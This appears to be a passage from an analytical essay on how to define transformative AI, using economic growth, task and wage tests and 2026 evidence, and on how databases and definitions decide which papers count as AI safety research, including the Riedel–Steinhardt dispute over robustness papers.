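At 3% annual growth, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Over 25 years, the economy roughly doubles at 3% growth and becomes about 700 times larger at 30%.

Industrialisation never produced growth as fast as 30% a year. On the income figures that Muehlhauser used, output per person grew by about 2.3% a year during the twentieth century. At 30% a year, with a constant population, the century's rise would take less than nine years. But industrialisation did accelerate growth by very roughly the proportion Cotra requires. Before 1800, income per person was nearly flat, so total output grew little faster than population, which was growing by well under 1% a year. Growth in total output later rose to 3%.

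Davidson took 30% seriously because growth has sped up before. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies has held steady for about 150 years. If AI could do people's work, extra output could pay for extra machine workers, and the loop might start again. The long history of acceleration is also a problem for defining a revolution as a break with the past. In a very crude analysis, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) places the industrial revolution almost exactly on the long-run trend.

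Cotra's full definition also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore meet her definition even if laws or habits kept it out of most workplaces. Statisticians could observe Davidson's explosive growth directly, but to apply Cotra's test before adoption is complete, somebody would have to model how full use would affect the economy, and economists could easily disagree about the model.

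### Is GDP too late a signal?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo quotes Cotra's definition as an example of a practice he considers unwise. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but not necessarily at the same time.

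AI would take time to speed up the world economy. Companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms, and AI would have to become cheaper than the workers it replaced. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could not do most people's jobs at a profit, but it might become the power behind a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so that economic growth never reflected what it could do.

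Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on one analogy, but the example shows that power can shift permanently while economic statistics look ordinary.

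One objection is that GDP is concrete and easy to measure, whereas nobody has a good way to measure a point of no return. Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise measure of the right thing, and he thinks the market value of leading AI projects is a significantly better indicator than world GDP. Another possible objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth will probably accelerate somewhat before a catastrophe. He answers that faster growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable could plausibly also cause at least one irreversible disaster. In the comments on the essay's forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better signal than world GDP, because growth would presumably speed up there first.

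Another weakness of GDP is that it weights goods and services by their prices. If AI made legal advice almost free, people might use far more of it even as its share of GDP fell.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong against using growth as a warning, but much weaker against using it to confirm that a transition has happened. Later confirmation is enough for an economic historian, but people who fund or classify safety research usually can't wait for it.

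### Tests based on tasks and wages

A task-based test measures how much human work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson's later framework, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2022. He measures the time from AI that could perform 20% of these tasks to AGI, which could perform practically all of them. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much computing power as training the 20% AI, after allowing for better algorithms.

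In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a later post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

The most exact test of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute asked forecasters when most members of its panel would agree that a system had met these criteria, rather than when a system would meet them.

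A wage-based test adds up the pay for the work that AI can do. One of Karnofsky's thresholds, for example, is half the world's wages. The result depends heavily on which year's wages are used. Suppose that translators earn $10 billion out of total wages of $100 billion, and that AI then learns to translate and drives their pay down to $1 billion. AI can do 10% of paid work at the old wages but only about 1% at the new ones, so using the new wages would make AI look less important because it had learned to translate. Karnofsky avoids this problem by fixing the year at 2016, and Davidson by fixing it at 2022.

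People may adopt a technology long after it becomes able to do a job. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind innovation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed how they work. Someone who judges by the tasks AI can do might therefore call it transformative a generation before someone who judges by economic growth.

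### AI at the end of 2026

Observed growth is far below the explosive threshold of 30% a year for world output. In the third quarter of 2026, output in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.7%, according to preliminary official figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The United States has several of the leading AI companies, so faster growth should appear there early. It also produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if its whole economy grew at 3.7%, the rest of the world would have to grow by nearly 40% a year to reach the threshold.

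American productivity growth has picked up, but by much less than economists' definitions require. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but several of those years came before chatbots were in wide use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set their threshold at 3 to 5 times the historical average. Their measure also includes capital, so the comparison is rough, but three times the 2007–2019 rate would be 4.5%. Even in the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 3.6%.

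The share of output that goes to workers is more suggestive. In the United States it fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and Trammell and Korinek would call AI transformative if it broke the long stability of this share. However, the share was already falling in the 2000s, and the figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes. Hourly pay still rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, but more slowly than productivity.

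American labor data show no sign of mass replacement of workers. Hours worked rose slightly in the third quarter, employers had 7.5 million openings in September, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. Young technology workers may be an exception. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, and some forecasters named AI as a cause.

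AI's effect on AI research is much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Its central finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

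The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR warned that the benchmark tasks are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

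Even if the figure is right, it doesn't meet Karnofsky's condition about science, which requires AI to work without human help. METR found that people assisted by AI still did most of the research, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

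The best evidence that AI has become transformative comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that had been open for decades, in some cases with people doing little more than checking and tidying the proof. This is scientific work of the highest quality, and it is hard to argue after it that AI lacks the reasoning ability for research. But most new technologies need experiments, whose results are slow to arrive and open to interpretation, while a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. Karnofsky's condition would also require someone to trace a transition to a theorem, and nobody can do that yet.

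His condition about paid work is probably still unmet when measured by jobs. In 2016, a large part of the world's workforce farmed, built, cooked, drove or cared for people, and AI cannot do most of that work unaided for what it would cost to employ a person. AI may be closer to meeting the wage threshold, because office work accounts for a larger share of the world's wages than of its jobs. To find out whether AI meets that threshold, researchers would need to list the tasks people were paid for in 2016 and test AI fairly on each.

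Definitions that require only the potential for transformative effects are easier to meet. For example, a system that helps a company build its successors nearly twice as fast as before is a good candidate for transformative AI under Dafoe's definition.

| Test | Evidence in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by over 30% a year (Davidson) | US business output growing at 3.7% | Not met |
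| Growth would be ten times faster if people used AI wherever profitable (Cotra) | Use is still far from complete | Cannot be decided by observation |
| Productivity growth at least 3 to 5 times the historical average (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | US output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Not met |
| AI breaks the pattern of growth or of workers' share (Trammell and Korinek) | US workers' share at a record low, cause unclear | Cannot be decided |
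| AI could do most paid work of 2016 (Karnofsky) | Much of the work is physical | Probably not met for jobs, undecided for wages |
| AI could do scientists' work unaided and so produce a transformative technology (Karnofsky) | Major proofs in mathematics, but mostly assisted research elsewhere | Not met |
| AI is broadly and irreversibly transformative, as electricity was (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | A modest rise in productivity | Cannot be decided |
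| AI could radically change welfare, wealth or power (Dafoe) | AI research nearly twice as fast at one company | Probably met |

### How experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and members of the public in April and May 2026. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8 by 2040, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. Together, these figures imply a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. Superforecasters gave similar figures, and the public expected AI to have less impact.

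The same experts expected AGI, by the survey's demanding definition, to take longer. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The comparison with the 35% is loose because that figure is an average and the AGI figures are medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to rival agriculture in impact without first outperforming good professionals at nearly all desk work.

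Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect far faster change. Their forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, says that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was their largest single reason for moving the dates earlier. Less than three months before, under even their most aggressive model, the speed-up they now infer had a probability below 4%.

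Kapoor and colleagues also call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations adapt, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also use "transformative" more broadly than Karnofsky does. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology, and *AI as Normal Technology* called electricity and the internet transformative, so they can call AI transformative without predicting another industrial revolution.

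People who expect rapid progress have the better recent forecasting record, at least on AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. By May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

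These results are weak evidence of how quickly hospitals, courts and factories will change. The fast forecast and the slow one could both come true. At the end of 2027, a few companies might have AI that outperforms their best researchers while the world economy still grows at about 3% a year. Cotra might then call the AI transformative because of what it would do if fully used, and Kokotajlo might fear that the point of no return had passed, but an economist who looked only at output would see nothing unusual.

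## Classifying papers by what motivated them

One can ask whether concern about transformative AI motivated a paper without deciding whether such AI has arrived. Riedel and Deibel based the inclusion rule for their 2020 database on that question. They wanted the database to help donors compare organisations and to provide a bibliography that later projects could build on, such as a continually updated review of the field. They also hoped it would help researchers who worry about transformative AI find each other's work.

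The rule has five parts:

- Concern for good outcomes from transformative AI must directly motivate the paper's contents, and the contents must substantively inform the problem of achieving them.
- The paper must have substantial content on safety, not just on capabilities.
- The intended readers must be researchers. Newspaper articles and recruitment pieces are out, but a widely read book with real research in it, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is in.
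- The paper must clear a very low bar of seriousness, which anything on a preprint server would pass. Blog posts face a higher bar, since they must be notable in the community.
- Peer review is unnecessary, so white papers, preprints and book chapters all count.

The first part, the motivation test, accounts for most exclusions. A paper need not mention transformative AI, but concern about its safety must have motivated the work, and relevance alone is not enough. Riedel and Deibel excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without that concern. They admitted that judging motivation is subjective. They gave adversarial examples as a topic that mostly fails the test, because they thought capabilities and near-term safety motivate most of that work.

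### Why Riedel settled on motivation

In the comments under the announcement, Riedel explained that he had wanted a rule that would meet four requirements:

1. It does not depend on a paper's importance or quality, which he and Deibel found too hard to assess.
2. It includes papers that are explicitly about the safety of transformative AI.
3. It does not include papers merely because they are relevant to the subject, since there are far too many.
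4. It does not exclude papers merely because they fail to mention the subject, since some researchers work in places where colleagues would find it too weird.

The second requirement covers the explicit papers. Among the rest, the third requirement prevents Riedel and Deibel from including every relevant paper, and the fourth prevents them from including none, so they have to choose some. The first requirement rules out simply choosing the most important ones. Riedel's solution was to look for papers that safety researchers are unusually likely to want to read and that safety donors will want to fund, because the work builds towards results on transformative AI more than most papers do. He said he was trying to convey this by "motivated", and conceded that it might still be too vague.

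He would have considered giving up the second or fourth requirement, but not the first or third, because those two kept the work manageable. The database was a side project that involved classifying more than 1,500 papers. Software could fetch a complete record in a click or two, so the laborious part, according to a comment under Riedel and Deibel's announcement, was contacting authors and classifying papers. Without the fourth requirement, they could have counted papers that name the subject. Anyone could have checked whether a paper met that rule, but it would have missed papers by researchers who had reason to keep quiet about their concerns.

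The four requirements narrow the choice of rule but don't determine it. For example, a rule that included every explicit paper and a random tenth of the relevant ones would meet all four, but it would be a poor rule. Classifying papers by motivation is a sensible choice, but it needs a separate justification.

### Technical safety, meta safety and borderline subjects

Riedel and Deibel sorted the papers they included into two categories. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of transformative AI systems, including alignment, robustness, verification (proving that a system meets a specification) and corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI lets people correct it or switch it off). Meta safety covers forecasting, governance, policy and strategy for deploying such systems. A review of technical research counts as technical. When papers are very speculative, it is harder to tell the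 two categories apart and to distinguish safety from other subjects, so Riedel and Deibel leaned toward including such papers.

Philosophy can count as technical safety, meta safety, or neither. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, counts as technical safety because it bears on how an AI should reason. Riedel and Deibel also generally included work on the foundations of decision theory for AGI. Philosophy about how people ought to deploy transformative AI is meta safety. They excluded work narrowly about the moral worth of animals, although they considered it relevant because an AGI with bad goals regarding animals would be a safety risk. They also generally excluded research on the safety of autonomous vehicles.

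These decisions make more sense under the counterfactual test than under a test of danger. If nobody had ever worried about transformative AI, carmakers would still study crashes and philosophers would still study animals, but far fewer people would ask which decision theory an AGI should use. A test of danger would favor research on self-driving cars, which can already kill people, over research on Newcomb's problem.

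The labels on individual papers are less consistent. *TAI safety research*, a dataset that researchers later used to test language models, includes 50 labelled examples. A blog post criticising one approach to decision theory counts as safety research, while a paper on how to act under uncertainty between moral theories does not. "Thread: Circuits", a project to reverse-engineer a neural network, doesn't count either. Two 2020 papers propose ways for machines to learn what people want from human feedback, and neither abstract mentions transformative AI, but only the paper with "safe" in its title is included. Another included paper estimates how often planets suffer doomsday events such as the breakdown of the vacuum, and its abstract doesn't mention AI. This looks like one of the mistakes Riedel and Deibel warned there would be.

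### The dispute over provable robustness

The reader who asked for Cohen and colleagues' paper was Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. He commented as "jsteinhardt" in December 2020 on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which announced the database. The database already included work on provable robustness that he had written with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, and he said he was biased. He was also glad that the database existed.

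Steinhardt thought the database favoured large organisations. It included AugMix, by Hendrycks and others, but not Hendrycks's other robustness paper from the same year, which had four times the citations. The main difference he could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He worried that this sort of bias would hurt junior PhD students most. He also named two papers from Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon, one by Cohen and one by Eric Wong, and could not see why the database should include his own work but not theirs.

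Riedel replied that the bias was towards organisations that focus on safety, and if anything towards small ones, which tended to answer his emails. He provisionally added the papers by Hendrycks and Wong, along with Cohen's. He thought Hendrycks's work would have happened even if nobody did research for the sake of safe transformative AI.

Steinhardt disagreed. He argued that excluding Wong's and Cohen's papers would, for consistency, mean excluding about half of the DeepMind papers, which covered almost identical topics and in some cases followed up on Wong's. He thought that most of the included papers from DeepMind and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, would fail the counterfactual test too. He suspected that a rule about motivation leads people to judge papers by an organisation's branding.

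Riedel would also drop most of those DeepMind papers, and he agreed that judging motivation can contribute to bias between organisations. But he said Steinhardt had misunderstood the word "motivation", which he used to describe the topic rather than the author's altruism. He meant whatever distinguishes a topic from other topics people could study, and in particular whether it is unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI.

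This reassured Steinhardt about younger researchers, but he still thought the rule was wrong in principle. He asked Riedel to imagine a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI, working on verification while academics ignored them. Steinhardt expected the database would reliably include their papers. In reality, verification had become popular because Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, had each written an early paper that gave others a promising approach. Steinhardt considered this strictly better than the MIRI case, yet its papers were less likely to be included under the rule. He argued that either the MIRI papers should be excluded too, or there were two kinds of verification work and only one was relevant, or the database was rewarding something other than impact.

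Riedel left the MIRI papers out. He admitted that he might have included them, because MIRI would probably have explained their connection to transformative AI, but he added that such an explanation could also mislead a non-expert into seeing a stronger connection than there was. When he found inconsistencies of this kind, he would lean heavily towards excluding all the papers involved, because nothing else was feasible with his resources.

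That answer is fair to Wong and Cohen, but it doesn't rebut Steinhardt's main point. It makes the database consistent by removing more papers on verification, a subject that Riedel and Deibel themselves list under technical safety.

### Could a reader tell the papers apart?

The disputed papers are hard to classify by motive because the work in them is so similar. Three examples are *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), and *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018). Like Cohen and colleagues, all three teams sought guarantees against alterations to an input up to a certain size. The outputs that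 an attacker could cause form a complicated set that is very hard to search exactly, so the researchers enclose it in a larger, simpler set. If nothing in the larger set changes the answer, no attack of that size can succeed.

The papers differ in how they draw the larger set. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units:

z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

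Suppose each input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants to make z₁ + z₂ as large as possible. The true maximum is 2.

- Gowal and colleagues' method tracks a separate range for each unit. Each can reach 2, so the bound on the sum is 4.
- Wong and Kolter's method limits each unit by straight lines that depend on the inputs. Here z₁ can be at most (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These add up to x₁ + 2, so the bound is 3.
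- Raghunathan and colleagues' method also takes account of how the two units constrain each other. A general inequality in their paper puts the bound at no more than 2√2, or about 2.83.

A tighter bound proves more about a given network, but a looser one can be much faster to compute. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to suit their loose bound and cut the best proven error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits from 3.67% to 2.23%. A reader can't tell from these differences in technique whether a researcher was thinking about transformative AI, and the papers' introductions don't mention it.

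| Paper | Reason given for the work | Institution and funding | Possible sign of concern about transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | End the "arms race" between attackers and defenders, since mistakes can be costly | Carnegie Mellon; DARPA, a US military research agency | None |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | End the same arms race | Stanford; Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and others | Funding |
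| Gowal and colleagues | Defences aimed at one attack fail against stronger ones | DeepMind | Affiliation |

The funding probably explains why the database included Raghunathan and colleagues' work. Riedel and Deibel counted the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, as a safety organisation, and they linked papers to organisations partly through acknowledged funding. But a grant is evidence of the funder's concerns, and Riedel's test was supposed to depend on the topic.

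Classifying papers by motivation without relying on branding is hard. Under the fourth requirement, a classifier may not count a paper's silence about transformative AI against it. But the classifier must then infer the paper's motivation from other evidence, and the easiest to find is the name of the institution or funder.

### What the counterfactual leaves open

Riedel's clarification in the comments doesn't match the counterfactual test that he and Deibel wrote down. Verification could meet the standard in his comments by being unusually likely to make transformative AI safer, yet fail the counterfactual test because a military agency would have funded it anyway. The reverse could happen with a paper on a far-fetched danger, which might exist only because its author worried about transformative AI but be unlikely to make it safer. Anyone applying the rule has to know which version takes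 priority, and the written criteria point to the counterfactual test.

The counterfactual version also has to specify how closely a replacement must match the original paper. Wong and Kolter described an earlier paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang as concurrent with theirs and by far the most similar. If either group had never started, the other would still have shown that such proofs were possible. But the earlier paper covered only two-layer networks, whereas Wong and Kolter's method worked on deeper ones and lowered the proven error rate on handwritten digits from 35% to 5.8%. It is therefore very likely that somebody would have proved networks robust anyway, but much less certain that somebody would have published this method.

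A time limit matters just as much, and Riedel and Deibel set none. Steinhardt agreed that papers similar to Hendrycks's would probably have appeared within three years, but he thought it unreasonable to require that a paper be harder to replace than that. If the rule excluded only work that others would have done within a year, many of the disputed papers might stay. A ten-year limit would exclude much ordinary science.

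### When companies study the same problems

The counterfactual is even harder to apply when a safety problem is also a commercial one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed that an AI should learn from its user what counts as success, instead of relying on a programmer to write it down. The DeepMind team presented this as a way to make agents behave as their users intend. But the team opened the abstract by noting that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is hard to use on real-world problems for which nobody can specify a suitable reward. A company that wanted to sell useful agents would have to solve the same problem. Even a member of the team might not know whether the work would have gone ahead for commercial reasons alone.

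For example, suppose that in one year, researchers worried about transformative AI publish 20 papers on a problem that nobody else studies, and all 20 pass the test. Five years later they publish another 20, while companies with products to sell publish 200 on the same problem. None of the 220 papers passes, because the companies would have studied the problem anyway. The count has dropped from 20 to zero, even though the number of papers on the problem has grown elevenfold.

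Zero is a useful answer for some purposes. A donor choosing where to give next may want to avoid problems that companies already pay to solve, and helping donors was one of Riedel's priorities. But a donor using that answer to judge an organisation's record would give the organisation no credit for later work on a problem it had persuaded an industry to take seriously. I think Steinhardt's objection succeeds on this point.

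Judging each paper by the circumstances in which it was written would help somewhat. The first 20 papers would then stay in the database however popular the subject became, as long as later reviewers didn't reclassify them with hindsight. The later papers would still drop out. Wong and Kolter's 2017 paper would too, because nothing in it suggests a concern with transformative AI.

The count also depends on whether one removes all worry about transformative AI, past and present, or only today's. Suppose that the companies took up the problem only because the first 20 papers showed that it was solvable. If nobody had ever worried about transformative AI, neither those papers nor the companies' 200 would exist, so all 220 later papers would pass the test. If one removes only today's worry, none of them passes. Riedel spoke of a world in which no research has this motivation, which seems to favour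 removing past worry too, but nobody can reconstruct that world with much confidence.

Steinhardt suggested including at least the early papers that opened an important line of work relevant to transformative AI, such as the first on adversarial examples. Riedel was very open to this, and thought that an ideal database would let notability make up for a less direct connection to the subject. He and Deibel already required blog posts to be notable, but he lacked the expertise to judge technical papers. He had read the abstracts of Wong and Kolter's paper and Raghunathan and colleagues' paper, and could not tell that either was notable. Citation counts would not have been enough, because he would have needed to know how many of the citations came from papers on the safety of transformative AI. He asked for expert collaborators instead.

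Another survey of the period, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, also barely covers adversarial examples and interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but it gives a simpler reason, which is that its author had not been following those fields. It still describes them as relevant to alignment, so readers know to look elsewhere for that work, which they would not learn from the label "not TAI safety research".

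Riedel has since found his experts in eight senior editors at The Alignment Journal, who have authority over scholarly decisions. A paper in the journal should be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". This is close to his 2020 description of papers that safety researchers would want to read, but it drops his first requirement, that the rule should not depend on importance. He and MacKinlay still caution in *An Alignment Journal* that a journal should not be too certain it can predict a paper's effect on the wider world. The acceptance criteria don't mention authors' motives, so a paper written for purely commercial reasons could qualify.

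## Classifying papers by their content or measured effect

Under the motivation test, a classifier has to work out why a paper was written, and the paper often doesn't indicate this. One alternative is to classify papers by subject, as the Emerging Technology Observatory does. Another is to measure whether a line of research makes AI systems safer or only more capable.

### The Observatory's definition

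The Emerging Technology Observatory counts a paper as AI safety research if it focuses on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in real use, with as few harmful side effects as possible. The definition refers to real use to cover a common problem, where a system passes its developers' tests but later fails because the data have changed or somebody feeds it malicious inputs. Analysts at Georgetown refined the definition by using it to label articles, and a program now labels articles by imitating their decisions.

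A paper is "focused on" safety only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. The connection must also be direct. An article on how to make an AI system keep to utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory, and that developers should therefore prefer it, probably wouldn't. For the same reason, the Observatory leaves out articles on new variants of gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks learn.

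"Intended functions" are those intended by whoever built or deployed the system. When developers haven't stated their intentions, the Observatory assumes that they don't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, it assumes that car designers don't intend their cars to kill people, and that designers of credit-scoring software don't intend illegal racial discrimination. Evidence of other intentions overrides this assumption. If a government buys face recognition to track dissidents and the system tracks them perfectly, the persecution is the system's function, so a paper on preventing it might well fall outside the definition, even though Karnofsky named surveillance as one of the ways AI could transform society.

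Under "side effects", only the direct effects of a deployed system's actions count. This excludes an article about how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. It also excludes much of what worries people about transformative AI, including mass unemployment and arms races, but not loss of control, since a system that resisted its operators would be causing harm directly.

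The Observatory also usually includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, reward specification (telling a system what counts as success), and monitoring and testing in real settings. It usually excludes research agendas, polls of researchers, studies that count papers, and most work on protecting privacy in machine learning. It includes methods that implement a particular definition of fairness, but not arguments about what fairness means. Papers whose main selling point is a better benchmark score are less likely to qualify. When a paper's relevance is unclear, the Observatory leaves it out.

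Governance research qualifies if it studies interventions that affect how a system performs, but research on public policy is "less likely" to qualify because it mostly concerns other people's incentives. For example, a paper on how hospital staff should supervise a diagnostic program would probably count, but a paper on licensing the program's developer probably wouldn't.

### Six cases under two rules

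The table applies this definition and the motivation test to six kinds of paper.

| Paper | Motivation test | Observatory's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A defence against adversarial pictures | Usually out | In |
| A method for reducing racial bias in hiring software | Almost certainly out | In |
| A method for keeping self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians | Usually out | Probably in |
| A decision theory for AGI | Usually in | Probably out |
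| A proposal for licensing developers of advanced AI | In | Probably out |
| A method for training AI from human feedback | Uncertain | Usually in |

The motivation test and the Observatory's definition give opposite verdicts in five of the six cases, though some verdicts are tentative. The Observatory doesn't list self-driving cars as a topic, but preventing unintended deaths on real roads easily fits its definition. Decision theory is harder to classify. A paper on how an AGI should reason is about an AI system's behaviour, but it is usually so abstract that it relates only indirectly to any deployed system, as with the article in praise of utilitarianism. It is uncertain whether research on human feedback passes the motivation test, because companies have commercial reasons to do it. Under the Observatory's definition, it usually counts as reward specification or alignment, unless the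 paper is mainly about benchmark gains.

These cases lie near the boundary, so they make the rules seem to conflict more often than they do. A paper on keeping a future AGI from disabling its off switch would probably satisfy both. But the Observatory's definition also includes work on present systems whatever its motive, while the motivation test includes abstract work and policy research that the Observatory would mostly leave out. Because each rule includes papers that the other excludes, scaling one count up or down won't give the other.

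### A definition based on harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broader and simpler rule, which they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The rule includes harms that a developer intended, so the paper on protecting dissidents would count. It also covers bias, misinformation, the concentration of power and human extinction.

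Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often act as if they held a different one. They describe two alternatives. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, so to count, work must use that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

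The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) resembles the Catastrophic Conception. It covers research on catastrophes that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. The institute calls this "AI existential safety research", which leaves "AI safety" free for other uses, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini say a new label wouldn't answer their objections, which apply to any separate discipline for existential risk.

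They ask which concept would be best to have, and judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the field's central research and whether using it would help reduce harm. They don't claim that the Safety Conception best describes current usage.

On unity, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and that little of it depends on the size of the eventual harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a boundary based on the size of the harm would divide research on a single problem. The Engineering Conception fits theoretical work poorly. Whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power is a central question in the field, and engineering methods are not the best way to approach it.

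To judge how each conception affects harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around a different one. The community that follows the Safety Conception chooses projects and experts only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two rule out some useful projects and experts in advance, so they should prevent less harm. They also worry about gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments while only one presents them as relevant to future systems, and under the Catastrophic Conception only that paper would count. Steinhardt had made much the same complaint about branding in the 2020 database.

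The comparison of communities proves less than it seems to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community sets priorities by harm prevented, which is largely why it prevents the most harm. A definition of a field doesn't normally include a rule for setting priorities. One group could study only catastrophes while another studied biased hiring software, without anyone having to neglect either. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that funders and officials neglect whatever falls outside the label "AI safety". That is plausible, but it needs evidence about how institutions behave.

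Some readers will worry that the Safety Conception would draw effort away from catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't. Someone who thinks human extinction is fairly likely this century will disagree with them, but about where the most harm lies rather than about definitions.

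### Does a harm-based definition admit too much?

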